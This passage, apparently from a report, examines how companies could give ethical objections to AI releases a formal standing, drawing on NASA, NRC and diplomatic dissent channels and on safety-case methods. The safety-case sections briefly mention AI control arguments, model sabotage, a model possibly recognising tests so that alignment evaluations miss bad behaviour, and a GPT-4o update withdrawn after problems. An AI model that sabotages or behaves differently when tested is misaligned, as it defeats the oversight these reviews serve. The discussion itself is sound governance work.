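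The two readings imply different remedies for AI companies. If the managers were reckless, better managers would solve the problem. If Vaughan is right, a conscientious release committee that always prefers data to impressions will sometimes make the same mistake, much as OpenAI did when it favored good A/B test results over its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The committee would need a different rule for cases where data are insufficient.

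### Four procedures for dissent

NASA, the NRC and the State Department have four such procedures between them. They differ in who can use them and in whether any action is delayed until the objection is answered.

| | Who may file | Who answers | By when | Does work stop? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA dissenting opinion | Members of a project team | The manager above the decision maker | No fixed limit | Preferably, but the project may go ahead at its own risk | Up to the head of NASA |
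| NRC non-concurrence | Employees who wrote, reviewed or must approve a document | A senior manager above the person who signs it | 11–15 business days | The document normally waits | None, but the next procedure is open |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | Employees and contractors | The head of the responsible office, or a deputy | 11–21 business days | Not automatically | Employees only, to the NRC's top official or the commissioners |
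| State Department Dissent Channel | American employees | The Policy Planning Staff | Usually 30–60 working days | No | None |

A second accident, the breakup of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, did much to shape NASA's procedure. Investigators found that engineers worried about damage to its wing had again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Under the 2021 version of NASA's rules for space flight programmes, a team member who loses an argument can accept the decision, disagree but support it, or file a dissent. If they file a dissent, they and the decision maker write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their two positions and the reasons for each. This account goes to the next manager up, and the manager above that one is notified. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and do the paperwork later. The written decision goes into the project's records.

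A NASA dissent needs a sound rationale but doesn't need numbers, so Boisjoly could have filed one. NASA also requires that when a decision puts human lives at risk, the people who will take the risk, or their representatives, formally consent. Applying this rule to the companion feature would help both groups of objectors, because to get lonely users' consent, the company would have to tell them that they might become dependent and that the affection is feigned.

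NASA's experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule shows both the value and the limits of these reforms. Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) recounts that Starliner took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 for a planned 8 to 14 days. Its propulsion system developed faults, and the capsule stayed for 93 days. NASA then brought it back empty because engineers could not predict the behaviour of its thrusters well enough. This time NASA treated uncertainty as a reason not to put people on board. The capsule landed safely, but that does not show that the caution was a mistake.

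The investigators, whose report NASA released in February 2026, were far more critical of how NASA and Boeing had got into this position. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) explains that the agency put the flight in the same category of mishap as Challenger and Columbia, though nobody died. According to Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026), the investigators described breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct as well as technical flaws. *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that the most troubling failure was "decision-making and leadership", not the hardware. NASA had its dissent procedure throughout, so a right to file a dissent evidently does not guarantee good decisions in a team that communicates badly.

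The NRC, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has one procedure for staff objections to draft documents and another for objections to positions it has already adopted. The procedure for drafts (NRC, 2020) is the closest match to an objection raised before a model release. An employee first has to try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, the employee fills in a form with the reasons for disagreeing and any alternatives, and ticks a box to ask for a written answer. A coordinator writes a short summary of the issues, and the objector corrects it until both agree. The coordinator then records what the agency did about the objection, or why it did nothing, in enough detail for an outsider to follow. Everyone who has to approve the document receives the form and may withdraw an approval they have already given.

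The responsible manager signs the document only after that. In rare cases, the manager can sign earlier, after consulting the head of the office that runs the programme. Managers may not blame the objector for the delay. The objector must still do any work that the final decision requires.

A Differing Professional Opinion challenges a position that the NRC has already adopted. Under the agency's rules (NRC, 2023), a panel of normally three experts reviews the objection. The objector may supply a list from which one member is chosen, and the panel should avoid including people who helped form the disputed position. The panel may not consider the objector's motives or qualifications, which is useful because a person with a selfish reason to object may still be right. The panel's report does not bind the official who decides, but the official must explain the decision in writing. An employee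 who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file on their behalf.

The NRC sped up both procedures in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that objections to draft documents had taken 59 business days, and that the agency did not always meet its 135-day target for the other procedure. Congress had asked that any delay be proportionate to an objection's importance for safety, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also urged the agency to settle differing opinions faster. The NRC now asks the staff who review an objection to work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials of the new process for draft documents, reviews took an average of 7.5 business days. Two trials are not many, but they suggest that much of the old delay came from reviewers fitting the work around their ordinary jobs.

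Another change could hurt objectors who have no data. The NRC now ranks objections by their safety significance and gives the important ones more resources. That is sensible if reviewers can tell which ones are important. But Boisjoly could not show how dangerous the cold was, and a screener who went by the available figures might have ranked his objection low. A company that copied the screening would do better to rank objections by how bad the harm would be if the objector were right.

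The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and a department rule from January 2026 still mentions it. It is the only one of the four intended purely for disagreement about policy. A 1998 version of the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* reserved it for "substantive foreign policy matters" and excluded complaints about management. A diplomat can therefore use it to argue that a policy is wrong without alleging a violation or predicting a measurable harm, which makes it better suited to objections of principle than the AI companies' reporting policies. The Policy Planning Staff, who advise the secretary of state, should acknowledge a message within two working days and later send a substantive reply. But the policy continues in the meantime, and the diplomat has no further appeal.

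### Do the procedures work?

According to Nuclear News, the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and its staff file about ten formal objections or fewer. AI companies may fear that a right to an answer would overwhelm them with complaints. The low number at the NRC is evidence that it wouldn't, though weaker evidence if staff there keep quiet because they are afraid.

There is some evidence that employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fear raising concerns, though most of it is about ten years old. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) placed the procedures for differing views among the three areas with the most room for improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that 68% of employees in the same year's survey said they could raise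 any concern without fear of retaliation. An older overview by the same advocacy group, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, reports that 53% thought their colleagues would not use the non-concurrence process to raise a safety concern.

The most alarming but weakest evidence comes from a 2016 survey of people who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion. Utility Dive reported on the survey, which was part of an internal Nuclear Regulatory Commission study. All the responses described exclusion from work activities and missed promotions, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, which publicised the study, pointed out that they could all have come from one person. So few people file that a survey of them can't measure how common retaliation is, though the result could easily deter others from filing.

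It is harder to tell how often an objection changes a decision. In a recent case, NRC staff proposed new rules for deciding which faults found by nuclear inspectors are serious enough to count. They told the commissioners that an employee had formally disagreed about the screening criteria. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved the proposal anyway, including those criteria. The commissioners at least knew of the disagreement, unlike the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch.

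The NRC could calculate a rough success rate for formal objections from its own forms. The cover sheet records whether the objector ended up agreeing, agreed with some of the changes, continued to object or dropped the matter, and whether the agency withdrew the document. A low rate would not prove the procedure useless, because managers may fix a draft informally to avoid a formal objection.

Diplomats have lost some of their most prominent disputes too. In 2025 some of them used the Dissent Channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting questions from Congress and discussion within the government, but the government dismantled the agency anyway. The diplomats' professional association publishes the journal, so it has reason to present the dissent favorably. Under State Department rules,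 anyone who retaliates against a dissenter can face disciplinary action, but the rules work only if somebody enforces them against senior people.

### Legal rules for values without numbers

Section 102(2)(B) of the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration alongside economic and technical factors. An agency planning a dam, for example, can't ignore the beauty of a valley just because nobody has put a price on it.

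The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to do the minimum needed to comply with the Act. Under its rules, an environmental report accompanied a reactor's licence application, but the licensing board did not have to consider the report unless someone raised the issue. In 1971 a federal appeals court rejected this, asking why the board should receive a report that it was free to ignore. The ruling distinguishes recording an objection from answering it, and these are separate rungs on the ladder of standing.

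The National Environmental Policy Act has never required agencies to decide in favor of unmeasured values. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that an agency can make an unwise decision under the Act as long as it is an informed one. The Act has also become weaker in practice. Congress kept section 102(2)(B) when it amended the Act in 2023, but in 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations that explained how to apply the Act. Under one of those regulations, agencies were not supposed to reduce a choice to a monetary calculation when important qualitative considerations were at stake. The Supreme Court also told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies when reviewing environmental studies.

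Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing new regulations, tells agencies to describe the effects they can't quantify, explain why they can't, and say which of these effects matter most. The budget office issued the circular in 2003 and revised it in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. Both versions take this basic approach to unquantified effects.

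If those effects seem important, the circular recommends a break-even analysis. The analyst works out how large the unmeasured harm would have to be to cancel the measured benefits. People can then discuss whether the harm is likely to be larger or smaller than that, which is often easier than estimating its size.

For the companion feature, suppose that the measured benefits to users and the company come to *B* dollars a year after costs, that *n* people use it, and that a share *r* of them become dependent. The feature breaks even if the harm to each dependent user is

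*h* = *B* / (*n* × *r*)

If *B* is $12 million, *n* is a million and *r* is 2%, *h* is $600. The committee then only needs to decide whether a year of dependence is worse than losing $600, and most people would probably say that it is. If only one user in a thousand becomes dependent, *h* rises to $12,000, and the answer is less obvious. Because the answer depends on *r*, the company could run a trial to find out whether *r* is closer to 2% or to 0.1%, instead of spending years arguing about the value of a person's independence.

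Agencies have used break-even analysis for dignity as well as for physical harm. In 2010 the US Justice Department adopted accessibility standards that required more space in some single-user toilets, although the measured costs of this requirement exceeded the measured benefits. The department could defend the rule without claiming to know what dignity is worth, because it calculated that the rule would break even if people with disabilities placed even a very small monetary value on greater safety and independence and on avoiding humiliation.

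With the same figures, the measured benefit is $12 a year per user of the feature. That will not persuade the reviewer who calls the companion deceitful, but colleagues with more moderate views would have to decide whether $12 justifies lying to someone.

### What an AI company could copy

A private company could adopt most of the steps in these procedures immediately. The best first step may be the NRC's requirement that the objector agree to the summary of the objection. If Google's reviewers had had this right in 2023, they would at least have known if an analysis of Bard went to senior leaders without the recommendation to block it. NASA's joint account of a disagreement serves the same purpose. Neither step takes more than a few days or gives the objector power over the final decision.

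Waiting to sign until an objection is answered would hurt a company with competitors more than it hurts the NRC, which has no rival that will license a reactor first if the answer takes three weeks. If ten objections a year each delayed a different launch by 15 business days, the delays would total 30 weeks. But the NRC tries to address an objection while other work on the document continues, and a company could do the same for objections that staff raise early. The full delay would then result mainly from objections raised just before launch. Some of these would be late because the objector had waited, and others because the company had shown the feature to reviewers at the last minute.

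The rules against retaliation would be easy to copy but harder to enforce. Government employees have legal protections that most staff at private companies lack, and an inspector general can investigate their complaints. The law can also protect private-sector staff in industries with a strong regulator. For example, the NRC (2026) sent a formal letter to Holtec, a private nuclear company, after inspectors found a "Chilled Work Environment", meaning that staff are reluctant to raise safety concerns. No American regulator has comparable powers to inspect AI companies for this problem.

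Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior engineer at the launch site, also argued against launching Challenger. After he told the Rogers Commission about his objection, Thiokol demoted him. Members of Congress responded by threatening the company's future NASA contracts, and Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints. Congress could do this because the public was paying for the boosters. A company that sells an AI companion to private subscribers would face similar pressure from its customers only if they found out about such a demotion and left.

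Public agencies also have to show their records to outsiders. In September 2026 two senior members of Congress wrote to the NRC, which was rewriting dozens of its regulations. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), asked for every formal objection that staff had filed against the changes, along with management's replies. They could ask for these because the NRC's rules required both to be in writing. An AI company might never show its written answers to outsiders, and a manager who knows that nobody else will read an answer has less reason to make it a good one. The company could get some of the same scrutiny by sending the objections and answers to its board or to outside assessors, though it would be choosing who reads them.

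## How can an ethical objection be argued in a safety case?

A written answer to an objection is much more useful if other people can check it. A safety case helps by setting out the whole argument for putting a system into use, so a critic can point to the exact step that looks wrong. British defence, nuclear and rail engineers have written safety cases for decades, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them. The fear that users will come to depend on the companion feature fits easily into a safety case, but the charge of deceit fits less well because it challenges what the case is meant to prove.

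### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "This reactor's shutdown system is reliable enough". That claim is divided into narrower claims, and those are divided again, until each one can be supported by evidence such as a test report. At every step, the case includes an explanation in ordinary language of why the narrower claims justify the broader one. A diagram of the case looks like a family tree, with the top claim above and the evidence below.

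In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter version of the method, in which the narrower claims must guarantee the broader one, as in a proof. Suppose a safety case lists five hazards and shows that each is under control. This guarantees safety only if there are no other hazards, so the case must also include and support a "side claim" that the list is complete.

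An ethical objector should read the side claims carefully. Suppose the companion's designers show that it responds well to talk of suicide and keeps children out, and conclude that it is harmless. A reviewer can reply, without measuring anything, that their list of harms is incomplete because it leaves out dependence.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates what a piece of evidence measures from what people want to infer from it. For example, the claim that a model scores well on OpenAI's test of emotional reliance is different from the claim that its users will not become dependent. A safety case that infers the second claim from the first has to justify that step.

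Bloomfield and Rushby judge that step by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One formula they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, gives evidence *e* for a claim *c* the weight

[*P*(*e* given *c*) − *P*(*e* given not-*c*)] / [*P*(*e* given *c*) + *P*(*e* given not-*c*)]

The result is close to zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the companion would pass the reliance test 95% of the time if its users stayed independent, and 85% of the time if many of them became dependent. A pass then has a weight of 0.10/1.80, or about 0.06.

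By comparison, the imaginary testers object to half of all defective models and a tenth of sound ones, so their objection has a weight of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, as evidence of a defect. An objection without a measurement can therefore be much stronger evidence than a passed test, even if most such objections are mistaken. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer grades such as "low" and "high" to exact figures, and the formula is mainly useful because it makes people ask whether a bad system would also have passed.

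### How a doubt enters the case

Anyone reviewing an Assurance 2.0 case can attach a doubt to any part of it. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", which is about as much as OpenAI's testers said of the GPT-4o update. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), the doubted claim then becomes "unsupported", however much evidence there is for it, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The case can't be called complete until somebody has dealt with the doubt.

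The first step in dealing with a doubt is to investigate it until it can be either dismissed or stated as a specific defeater. Some defeaters, which philosophers call undercutting, challenge the link between the evidence and the claim. One example is the complaint that the reliance test measures the wrong thing. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which users became dependent.

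Developers can refute a mistaken defeater and keep the exchange in the file for the next person who has the same worry. If the defeater is right, they must change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is insignificant. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want developers to eliminate all but negligible risks and to consider how many they have accepted as well as how serious each one is.

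An objector gains standing when their doubt enters a safety case, because the company must then record the doubt, answer it and hold the release until the answer is ready. Those who want the release also bear the burden of proof. But a safety case has these effects only if the company refuses to launch without a complete one and lets people outside the product team add doubts.

The rule is also easy to abuse, because one vague sentence can hold up a release. Managers can also do the opposite and label a serious doubt negligible the day before launch. Requiring people to give reasons makes both harder. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and lists 16 things to record about each defeater, including who raised it, the assumptions behind it, how severe and likely the problem is, why anyone dismissed it, what risk remains and what should prompt the team to reconsider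 it. The paper also recommends keeping rejected arguments, since they can be as informative as accepted ones.

The cards would suit the dependence objection but only partly suit the charge of deceit. Gohar and colleagues accept an ethical benchmark as grounds for a defeater, so the reviewer could cite a company principle of honesty. But the reviewer would have trouble filling in the likelihood, because on this view the company is certain to deceive people if it launches.

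Recording the objector's expertise helps an auditor see which kinds of problem nobody was qualified to notice, but it could also encourage managers to dismiss a junior employee's objection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels avoid this risk by ignoring qualifications. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two systems so far and have yet to study them with users.

### The Nimrod safety case

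In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people who worked on it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The task became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

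Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the manufacturer had not properly closed off or mitigated 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed off the safety case anyway, during a PowerPoint session. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

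The open risks are the most worrying detail because they suggest that recording an objection may not be enough. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, these risks would have left the top claim unsupported. But people have to apply those rules, and people who already believe that the aircraft is safe will treat an open risk as unfinished paperwork. A product team could just as easily assume that the companion is safe because millions of people already use similar apps.

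Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argue that a system is safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. He wanted the armed forces to call them "Risk Cases", write them in-house, keep them short and give a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment. At an AI company, those people would include the hands-on testers and the staff who read users' complaints.

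A new name won't do much by itself. It would be more practical to have a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is *not* safe, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. A countercase is in one way easier to write than the original case, because a single strong defeater is enough. The four reviewers who dislike the companion could write one in a few days, probably with more energy than a colleague asked to play devil's advocate.

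Haddon-Cave also cites a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the authors admit that something doesn't quite work but explain why this is fine. Any safety case with a long list of residual risks may be an example. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, now has a chapter on such traps that draws on the Nimrod.

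Despite all this, Haddon-Cave considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. One bad case doesn't prove him wrong, but there is also little evidence that he is right. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified the method with theory and with plausible, common-sense arguments. An AI company that adopts safety cases should therefore keep checking whether they catch problems that its other reviews miss.

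### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre GovAI published a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support this. The first is that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

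This is an inability argument, because its conclusion is that the model can't do the damage. If the model can, the safety case may instead use a control argument, which relies on safeguards to prevent the damage, or a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the model not to cause it. The institute has also worked with Redwood Research, a non-profit, on a sketch of a control argument, in which testers make a model try to leak data and check whether the safeguards stop it.

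None of these arguments fits the companion well. Its designers can't argue inability, because they built it to sound affectionate. They could use control to limit dependence, for example by having it suggest a break after an hour, but they would then need evidence that users take the break. A trustworthiness argument would help little, because the companion could do exactly what its designers intended and still leave people dependent.

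Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template and tried to calculate how confident a decision maker could be in the top claim. They worked with a small fragment made up of seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent and each has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that all seven are right is *p*⁷. To reach 95% overall, each part needs

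*p* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

With 90% confidence in each of seven parts, the total would be 48%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in claims that involve predicting the future, and a complete safety case has far more than seven parts. Confidence in a claim can be higher if several different arguments support it. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to succeed give a 96% chance that at least one does.

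These figures should make a release committee more patient with objectors who can't quantify their worry, since the people arguing for release also have trouble quantifying their confidence. The calculations can also mislead, because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, cutting a branch out of an argument raises the calculated confidence in the top claim by leaving fewer things that could be wrong. A team could appear more certain that the companion is safe by deleting the whole discussion of dependence. The remedy is to calculate confidence only after checking that the supporting claims guarantee the top one, which they no longer do without that branch. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from every one.

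Some practitioners just count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that shows the number resolved next to the total, so 9|10 means that one of ten is still open. The score is easy to read but hard to interpret, because the open defeater may be the only one that matters.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest that developers prioritise defeaters by how much each one could damage the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much effort it would take to resolve. This is sensible for technical doubts, but objections of principle take a lot of effort and may never be resolved, so they could easily stay at the bottom of the list until the launch. A company could prevent this by setting a date for answering each defeater, whatever its rank.

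Another proposal is to have language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. Other people could then repeat the exercise, which they can't easily do with a human panel. This might work for forecasting cyberattacks, but it seems unwise for judging whether a company's own chatbot deceives people, especially if the company also trained the panel's models.

Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting the results to executives in pictures where possible, since executives may have little technical background. Haddon-Cave had warned engineers that people can be "dazzled" by a coloured diagram and forget to ask whether the argument is any good. An executive deciding on the companion would learn more about the two objections from one page of text than from a diagram. Barrett and colleagues' best recommendation is that developers bring in outsiders to attack the case, because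 developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### Anthropic's "strong argument" and its outside reviewers

The central idea of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similar to a safety case. Anthropic used to define levels of danger and list the safeguards for each. It now recommends that any developer whose model crosses certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. If a model has wide access to sensitive systems, for example, the developer should argue that the model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

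This is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic requires itself to make such an argument only when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, though it also promises to match their precautions if all of them can make strong arguments. The policy gives no test for whether an argument is strong enough, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas about this. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

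For now, Anthropic is experimenting with outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers receive a version with few or no redactions and must state whether they disagree with any of the key claims, and why. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep Anthropic's secrets but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about its conduct. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on staying on good terms with AI companies.

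The rule that reviewers state their disagreements is valuable because it lets readers assume that a reviewer who lists no disagreement with a claim considered it and had no serious complaint. The public can't assume the same about internal critics at Anthropic, because it may never see their comments.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in only two situations. One is when a report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may then be private. The board and the Trust get the report after the chief executive has approved it, and the reviewers get it within a week of them, so the model may be in use before anyone outside has commented. Anthropic hopes to complete the reviews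 earlier in future. The policy does not require it to reply to them.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave an example of useful disagreement in its 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but had reservations about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. In particular, it thought the alignment tests could have missed some bad behaviour, partly because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

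In safety-case terms, METR accepted the top claim but attached an undercutting defeater to some of the evidence. This is more helpful than a yes or no because Anthropic learns which part of its argument to repair, and readers can see that the same evidence may not be enough for a more dangerous model.

Reviews like this still wouldn't cover the companion, because the Risk Reports deal with catastrophes and Anthropic picks reviewers for their knowledge of dangerous capabilities and misleading evaluations. A company could use the same procedure for a contested consumer feature if it chose reviewers who know about loneliness and ethics.

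### Putting an ethical claim at the top

Most safety cases are about injury or damage, but the format doesn't require this. In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023), Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues start from the claim that it is ethically acceptable to use a system for its intended purpose. The people writing a case have to discuss the system's benefits, its risk of harm and its effect on people's autonomy, then argue that all three are distributed fairly among everyone affected. They also need to be transparent enough about the system for others to believe them.

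A large total benefit would then no longer settle the debate about the companion, because the designers would have to explain why it is fair for some lonely users to become dependent so that others can enjoy a friendly voice and the company can earn more. The charge of deceit would also clearly be relevant, since people can't freely choose a relationship they misunderstand.

Habli and another group of colleagues later proposed, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), that a safety case should be balanced, integrated and grounded. Developers would weigh safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness, connect the ethical and technical parts of the argument, and build on what safety engineers already know. A team then can't hand the ethics to a separate committee and forget about it, but the case becomes longer, and Haddon-Cave objected to long safety cases.

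*Ethical assurance* (2022), by Christopher Burr and David Leslie, has a related aim. It proposes that developers build arguments for properties such as fairness throughout a project, starting by reflecting on its goals and the people it affects. Records of how the team made its decisions can then serve as evidence alongside test results. Like Stanford's review of research proposals, this process would raise the issue of feigned affection before anyone had built the companion.

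All three approaches can include ethical objections that an ordinary safety case would leave out. But they depend on someone's judgment of what is fair or acceptable, and people who disagree can use the same template to reach opposite conclusions. A company that wants to release a model will also find it easy to write a favourable paragraph about autonomy, so ethical cases need defeaters as much as technical ones do.

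### The companion as an argument tree

A short safety case for the companion might look like this:

- **Top claim:** It is acceptable to release the companion.
  - **Precise version:** The companion does not harm its users.
    - **Claim 1:** It responds safely to people in a crisis. *Evidence:* scores on tests about suicide and self-harm.
    - **Claim 2:** Its users do not become dependent on it. *Evidence:* scores on a test of emotional reliance.
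    - **Side claim:** There is no other serious way in which it could harm them.

The reviewer who fears dependence attaches a defeater to claim 2: the test rates the companion's responses, and nobody has shown that lonely people won't become dependent on a companion that scores well. This leaves claim 2 and every claim above it unsupported. The reviewer should write down what evidence would close the defeater, so that the argument doesn't go on forever.

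For example, the reviewer might ask for a six-month trial that randomly assigns lonely volunteers to either the warm voice or a plain one. The two sides could agree beforehand on a questionnaire and a score that counts as dependence. They could also agree that the defeater is refuted if the 95% confidence interval rules out a rate of dependence two or more percentage points higher with the warm voice.

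The size of the trial matters a great deal. Suppose that 5% of users become dependent with either voice, so the warm one does no extra damage. With *n* people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / *n*)

With 1,000 in each group, the margin is 1.9 percentage points. The warm voice would pass only if it did about as well as the plain one in the trial or better, so even a harmless warm voice would fail nearly half the time by chance. With 3,000 in each group, the margin is 1.1 points, and a harmless voice would pass about 94% of the time. The product team therefore has a good reason to pay for the larger trial.

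The reviewer should also look closely at the comparison, because this trial can't detect dependence that both voices cause equally. Claim 2 would have to be narrowed to "the warm voice does not make many *more* people dependent than a plain one does." Whether "many" should mean two in a hundred, or 20,000 people among a million users, is also an ethical question.

If the trial shows a clear increase, the company has to change the feature or drop it, because it can't honestly call thousands of dependent users a negligible residual risk. If the result is unclear, the defeater stays open. The company might then defend a smaller claim, such as that it is acceptable to offer the companion to 10,000 people for a year and watch what happens. Aircraft certification offers some precedent. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a new type of airliner at first needs assurance for only its first few months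 and first few aircraft, and that its makers can build on that experience. For the companion, though, the first few months would prove little, because a habit can take longer to form.

The reviewer who objects to deceit raises a defeater against the step from "The companion does not harm its users" to "It is acceptable to release the companion", and does not dispute either numbered claim. The product team has assumed that anything harmless is acceptable. The reviewer denies this, so even a perfect trial would not weaken the objection.

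Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby mention in a footnote that somebody may challenge the step that makes the top claim precise. The whole case may then be establishing the wrong claim, and no calculation can determine which parts to change. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the computer scientist Cliff Jones making a similar point about software. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but they can't use mathematics to determine whether the specification is useful.

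The company could respond by adding a third claim, that the companion does not deceive its users. Some of the dispute would then be factual. If a survey found that one user in five believed the companion really cared about them, that would count against the new claim, and clearer reminders might help. But the reviewer may think that performing affection for money is wrong even when every user knows it is a performance. The product team would have to answer with an argument, such as a comparison to a waiter whose warmth is part of the job. That argument and the reviewer's reply would go into the file, where the board or an outside reviewer could judge them.

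Listing the charge of deceit as a residual risk would be a mistake, because residual risks have to be insignificant and this objection is insignificant only if it is wrong. A manager who lists it there has rejected it without giving a reason. The company could also limit the top claim to harm and address deceit in a separate document. That would be honest, as long as nobody then presents the safety case as proof that the launch is acceptable.

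The safety case lets an outsider see each of these choices and check whether the company has answered the objection or avoided it. It can't determine who should write the top claim. If the product team writes it, the case will probably be about harm, because the team knows how to test for that. Lonely users or the four reviewers might write a different claim. They should at least get to argue about it before anyone collects evidence, because a company that has just paid for a trial with 6,000 volunteers will be reluctant to accept that it tested the wrong thing.

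## What procedure would give objections standing without blocking every release?

A company could promise to answer every serious objection in writing and to hold the launch for a short time. This falls between treating objections as advice, as most AI companies do now, and giving objectors a veto, because managers could not ignore an objection but could still reject it. It need not delay many releases if reviewers see a feature a few weeks before its launch date.

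### Advice, a hold or a veto

If objections are only advice, the executive who approves the launch keeps all the power. The design causes no delay that the executive doesn't want, but it can cause trouble later, as it did when OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update. Management can also abuse it by asking for advice after it has decided, as OpenAI did with its council on adult mode, and then telling critics that it consulted experts.

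A duty to answer objections, combined with a hold on the release, lets an objector take up some of a manager's time and delay the launch by a few weeks. It also gives power to whoever writes the answer and to the board, which hears about disputes that might otherwise never reach it. The company loses whatever sales or head start those weeks would have brought. An employee with a grudge could use the hold to make a colleague's launch miss an important conference, and a manager could reply with a page of polite boilerplate.

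A veto gives power to its holder and to whoever appoints the holder. The holder can block a release permanently, and the company then loses the product's whole value. The holder can also bargain, for example by offering to approve a release in exchange for computing time. A company that dislikes refusals can appoint someone who will approve every release.

The arithmetic is bad for individual vetoes. Suppose that ten reviewers each have one, and that each wrongly objects to one sound feature in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them stops a given sound feature is

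1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so about two thirds of the company's sound features would never launch. If a veto needed four of the ten reviewers, it would stop only about 1.3% of them. But then a lone reviewer who had noticed something the others missed could stop nothing. It would also be unclear how to count the four who dislike the companion feature, since they object for two unrelated reasons.

A mistaken veto also does more harm than a mistaken hold. In the earlier example, one objection in ten was right and a bad release did 20 times as much damage as a delay. Stopping the release for good therefore prevents expected damage equal to two delays, but nine times out of ten it destroys a sound product. That is worthwhile only if losing a sound product does less than 2/0.9, or about 2.2, times as much damage as a delay, and most products are worth more than that. If a release could contribute to a catastrophe,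 the damage is far more than 20 delays and a veto makes more sense.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

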